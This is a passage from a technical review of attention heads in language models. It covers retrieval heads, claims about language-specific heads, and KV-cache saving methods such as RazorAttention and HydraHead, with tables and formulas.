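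Retrieval heads also mattered for other tasks that require information from the prompt. In a version of Mistral-7B, removing them lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% and 23.1% in two tests. On reasoning problems, removing them did substantial harm when the model wrote out its steps, which requires referring back to the question, but made little difference when it gave only the answer. This is good evidence that the heads help the model use the prompt, because the harm from removing them depends on how much the task requires the prompt.

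#### Whether the same heads recur

Retrieval scores in a base model and its later versions correlated above 0.8, so further training mostly preserved the retrieval heads. Correlations between model families were below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to different training data and methods, but we would expect it anyway because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Retrieval heads recur across families, but a list of them from one family can't be used to locate them in another.

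#### What the score leaves out

The retrieval score measures where a head attends while the model writes, not what the head adds to the output, so a head can get credit for a word that another head copied. Induction heads can also score. Once the model has written "eat a", which also appears in the needle, an ordinary induction head would attend to "sandwich". Only the start of the answer requires the model to find the needle from the question. Wu and colleagues regard the two types as different because retrieval heads find the information the context requires while induction heads continue patterns, but their score does not separate them.

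### English heads and Hindi heads

Head types based on language have much weaker support. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026) looked for them in a compressed version of Aya-23, an 8-billion-parameter model that covers 23 languages. Naufil removed each of the 384 heads in 12 late layers, one at a time, and tested the model on the same 500 questions in English and Hindi, using GPT-3.5 as the judge.

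Naufil sorted the heads into four groups by whether removing each one changed the score in English only, Hindi only, both languages or neither. A change in either direction counted, and the paper gives no minimum size. It lists 31 heads that affected only English and 12 that affected neither language. By this standard, 97% of the heads affect the score in at least one language. In Michel and colleagues' translation model, by contrast, removing a single head rarely had a statistically significant effect.

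One example suggests that many of these effects come from questions the model only just gets right or wrong. The model correctly answered "insoluble uranium compounds" when asked which type of substance poses the greater risk. Removing any one of eight heads, spread over seven layers, changed its answer to "soluble uranium compounds". If the two answers were nearly tied, almost any disturbance could have changed the outcome.

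Naufil wanted to make a model cheaper to run by removing the heads for unwanted languages. The paper doesn't report the direct test, which would be to remove all the English heads together and measure the model's performance in both languages on new questions. It cites a 2021 study of translation models by Kim and colleagues, who found that the most important heads were much the same for different pairs of languages.

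### Saving memory with retrieval heads

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text, and Wu and colleagues say it takes more than 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B. If only a few heads use distant tokens, the model could discard most of the cache for the others.

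In *RazorAttention*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a system on this idea but defined retrieval heads differently. They repeated 2,500 random tokens four times and selected the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores, plus the 1% that attended most to earlier copies of the current token. They call the second group "echo heads", although these heads behave like duplicate-token heads.

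The selected heads keep the whole cache. Each of the others keeps the first four tokens and the most recent fifth of the text, or the most recent 4,000 tokens if that is more. A "compensation token" stands in for everything the head has dropped. Its key and value are the averages of the dropped keys and values, and the softmax counts it once for every dropped token. For a long text, the share of the cache that remains is about

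$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

This saves 68%, close to the 70% the researchers claim. With the same settings, the unselected heads would keep half their cache on an 8,000-token text, and the saving would be only about 42%.

The table gives average scores on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts. H2O, a rival method, drops low-attention tokens in every head.

| Model | Full cache | RazorAttention | H2O |
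|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 36.03 | 35.87 | 34.16 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 46.15 | 45.97 | 44.29 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.44 | 34.86 | 32.89 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 36.41 | 36.45 | 35.69 |

A control experiment provides the best evidence that the choice of heads matters. On one set of questions about long documents, the model scored 46.94% when every head kept its full cache and 45.48% when only the retrieval heads did. It scored 40.7% when random heads kept theirs instead, which was no better than the 40.81% it scored when no heads did.

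Tang and colleagues used yet another definition for Baichuan2-13B. In that model, each head subtracts a penalty from its attention scores that grows with distance, at a rate $l_h$ specific to the head. If the content of two tokens can add at most $B$ to the score, they estimate that the attention weight falls below a small number $\epsilon$ beyond about

$$L_h = \frac{B + \log(1/\epsilon)}{l_h}$$

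tokens. With $B = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, a head with a rate of 0.5 reaches about 34 tokens back, and a head with a rate of 0.005 reaches about 3,400. Here a retrieval head is simply one with a long reach, whatever it does with the distant tokens. The name "retrieval head" thus covers heads selected by copying from a needle, by continuing random sequences, and by how far they can attend.

### Heads that share keys and values

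Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In Llama3-8B, each group has four heads. The circuits of head $h$ in group $g$ are then

$$W_{QK}^{h} = W_Q^{h}\,(W_K^{g})^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV}^{h} = W_V^{g}\, W_O^{h}$$

Each of the four heads has its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$, so they can attend to different tokens, write different things and have different roles. But they share keys and values, so researchers cannot change the keys or values for one head without affecting the other three.

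The group is the natural unit for saving memory. If one head in a group qualified as a retrieval head, Tang and colleagues kept the full cache for all four. If the selected 15% of heads were scattered at random, about 48% of the groups would contain at least one of them ($1 - 0.85^4$), and the memory saving on a long text would fall from 68% to about 42%. The actual saving depends on how much retrieval heads cluster in the same groups. An accurate label for a single head can therefore be of limited use to an engineer who can only treat the group as a whole.

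### Giving heads different kinds of attention

Other designs change how the less important heads attend. Tan and colleagues cite DuoAttention, which keeps full attention for heads marked as critical and gives the others a sparse form that covers fewer tokens. Their own design, HydraHead, gives the other heads linear attention, which condenses all earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. Processing long texts then takes much less computation, but exact words are hard to recover from the summary.

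Models that combine the two kinds of attention usually alternate between whole layers. Tan and colleagues argue for assigning them head by head, because on a retrieval task only a few heads in a layer contributed much to the right answer, while many others in the same layer were nearly inactive. The outputs of successive layers also changed gradually, so there was no clear place to switch from one kind of attention to the other.

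HydraHead is a modified version of Qwen3-1.7B that keeps full attention in only some of its heads. Choosing those heads took only a few runs on a small set of examples. The model was then retrained to imitate the original and trained further on long texts. With full attention in one eighth of its heads, HydraHead performed as well on long texts as a model that kept full attention in a quarter of its layers.

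That comparison is more informative than the headline result, an improvement of more than 69% over Qwen3-1.7B on needle tests with 512,000 tokens. HydraHead had received about 15 billion tokens of additional training, so the improvement does not come from the choice of heads alone. Retraining also makes it harder to draw conclusions about roles, because the heads with linear attention could adapt and the remaining heads may have taken over some of their functions. The result shows that the original heads were a good guide to where full attention is needed, but it does not show that they kept their roles.

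### A ranking or a set of types

These systems give good evidence that heads differ in a way that matters in practice. Protecting a carefully chosen 15% of heads works better than protecting a random 15%, which would not happen if all heads used distant tokens to the same degree. The same selection test also worked in models from different companies, though it picked different heads in each.

However, the engineers didn't need separate types. They needed an ordered list of heads and a decision about how many to protect. Tang and colleagues varied the number of protected heads in Qwen1.5-7B and measured accuracy on the needle test:

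| Heads with a full cache | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1% echo, 5% induction | 69.54 |
| 1% echo, 8% induction | 78.40 |
| 1% echo, 11% induction | 84.55 |
| 1% echo, 14% induction | 86.59 |
| All heads | 87.05 |

Each addition helped less than the one before, as we would expect if usefulness declined gradually from head to head, but four settings are too few to rule out a boundary. Tang and colleagues chose 14% as a compromise between memory and accuracy, so the cutoff doesn't mark the edge of a natural class.

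Two findings give some support to sorting heads into types rather than only ranking them by score. In Wu and colleagues' models, about half or more of the heads had a retrieval score of exactly zero, which suggests a real difference between heads that sometimes copy from the needle and heads that never do. In Llama-2-7B-80K, adding 1% of echo heads to the protected heads clearly improved retrieval, and a ranking by induction score alone would not have singled out those echo heads. A second ranking could identify them, however, without requiring each head to belong to a single class.

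Unlike a ranking, an account of what the heads do can also suggest where a system might fail. For example, a system that selects heads using random tokens may miss the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found. It may then discard memory that the model needs to translate or paraphrase a distant passage, yet still pass a test that only requires copying a sentence word for word.
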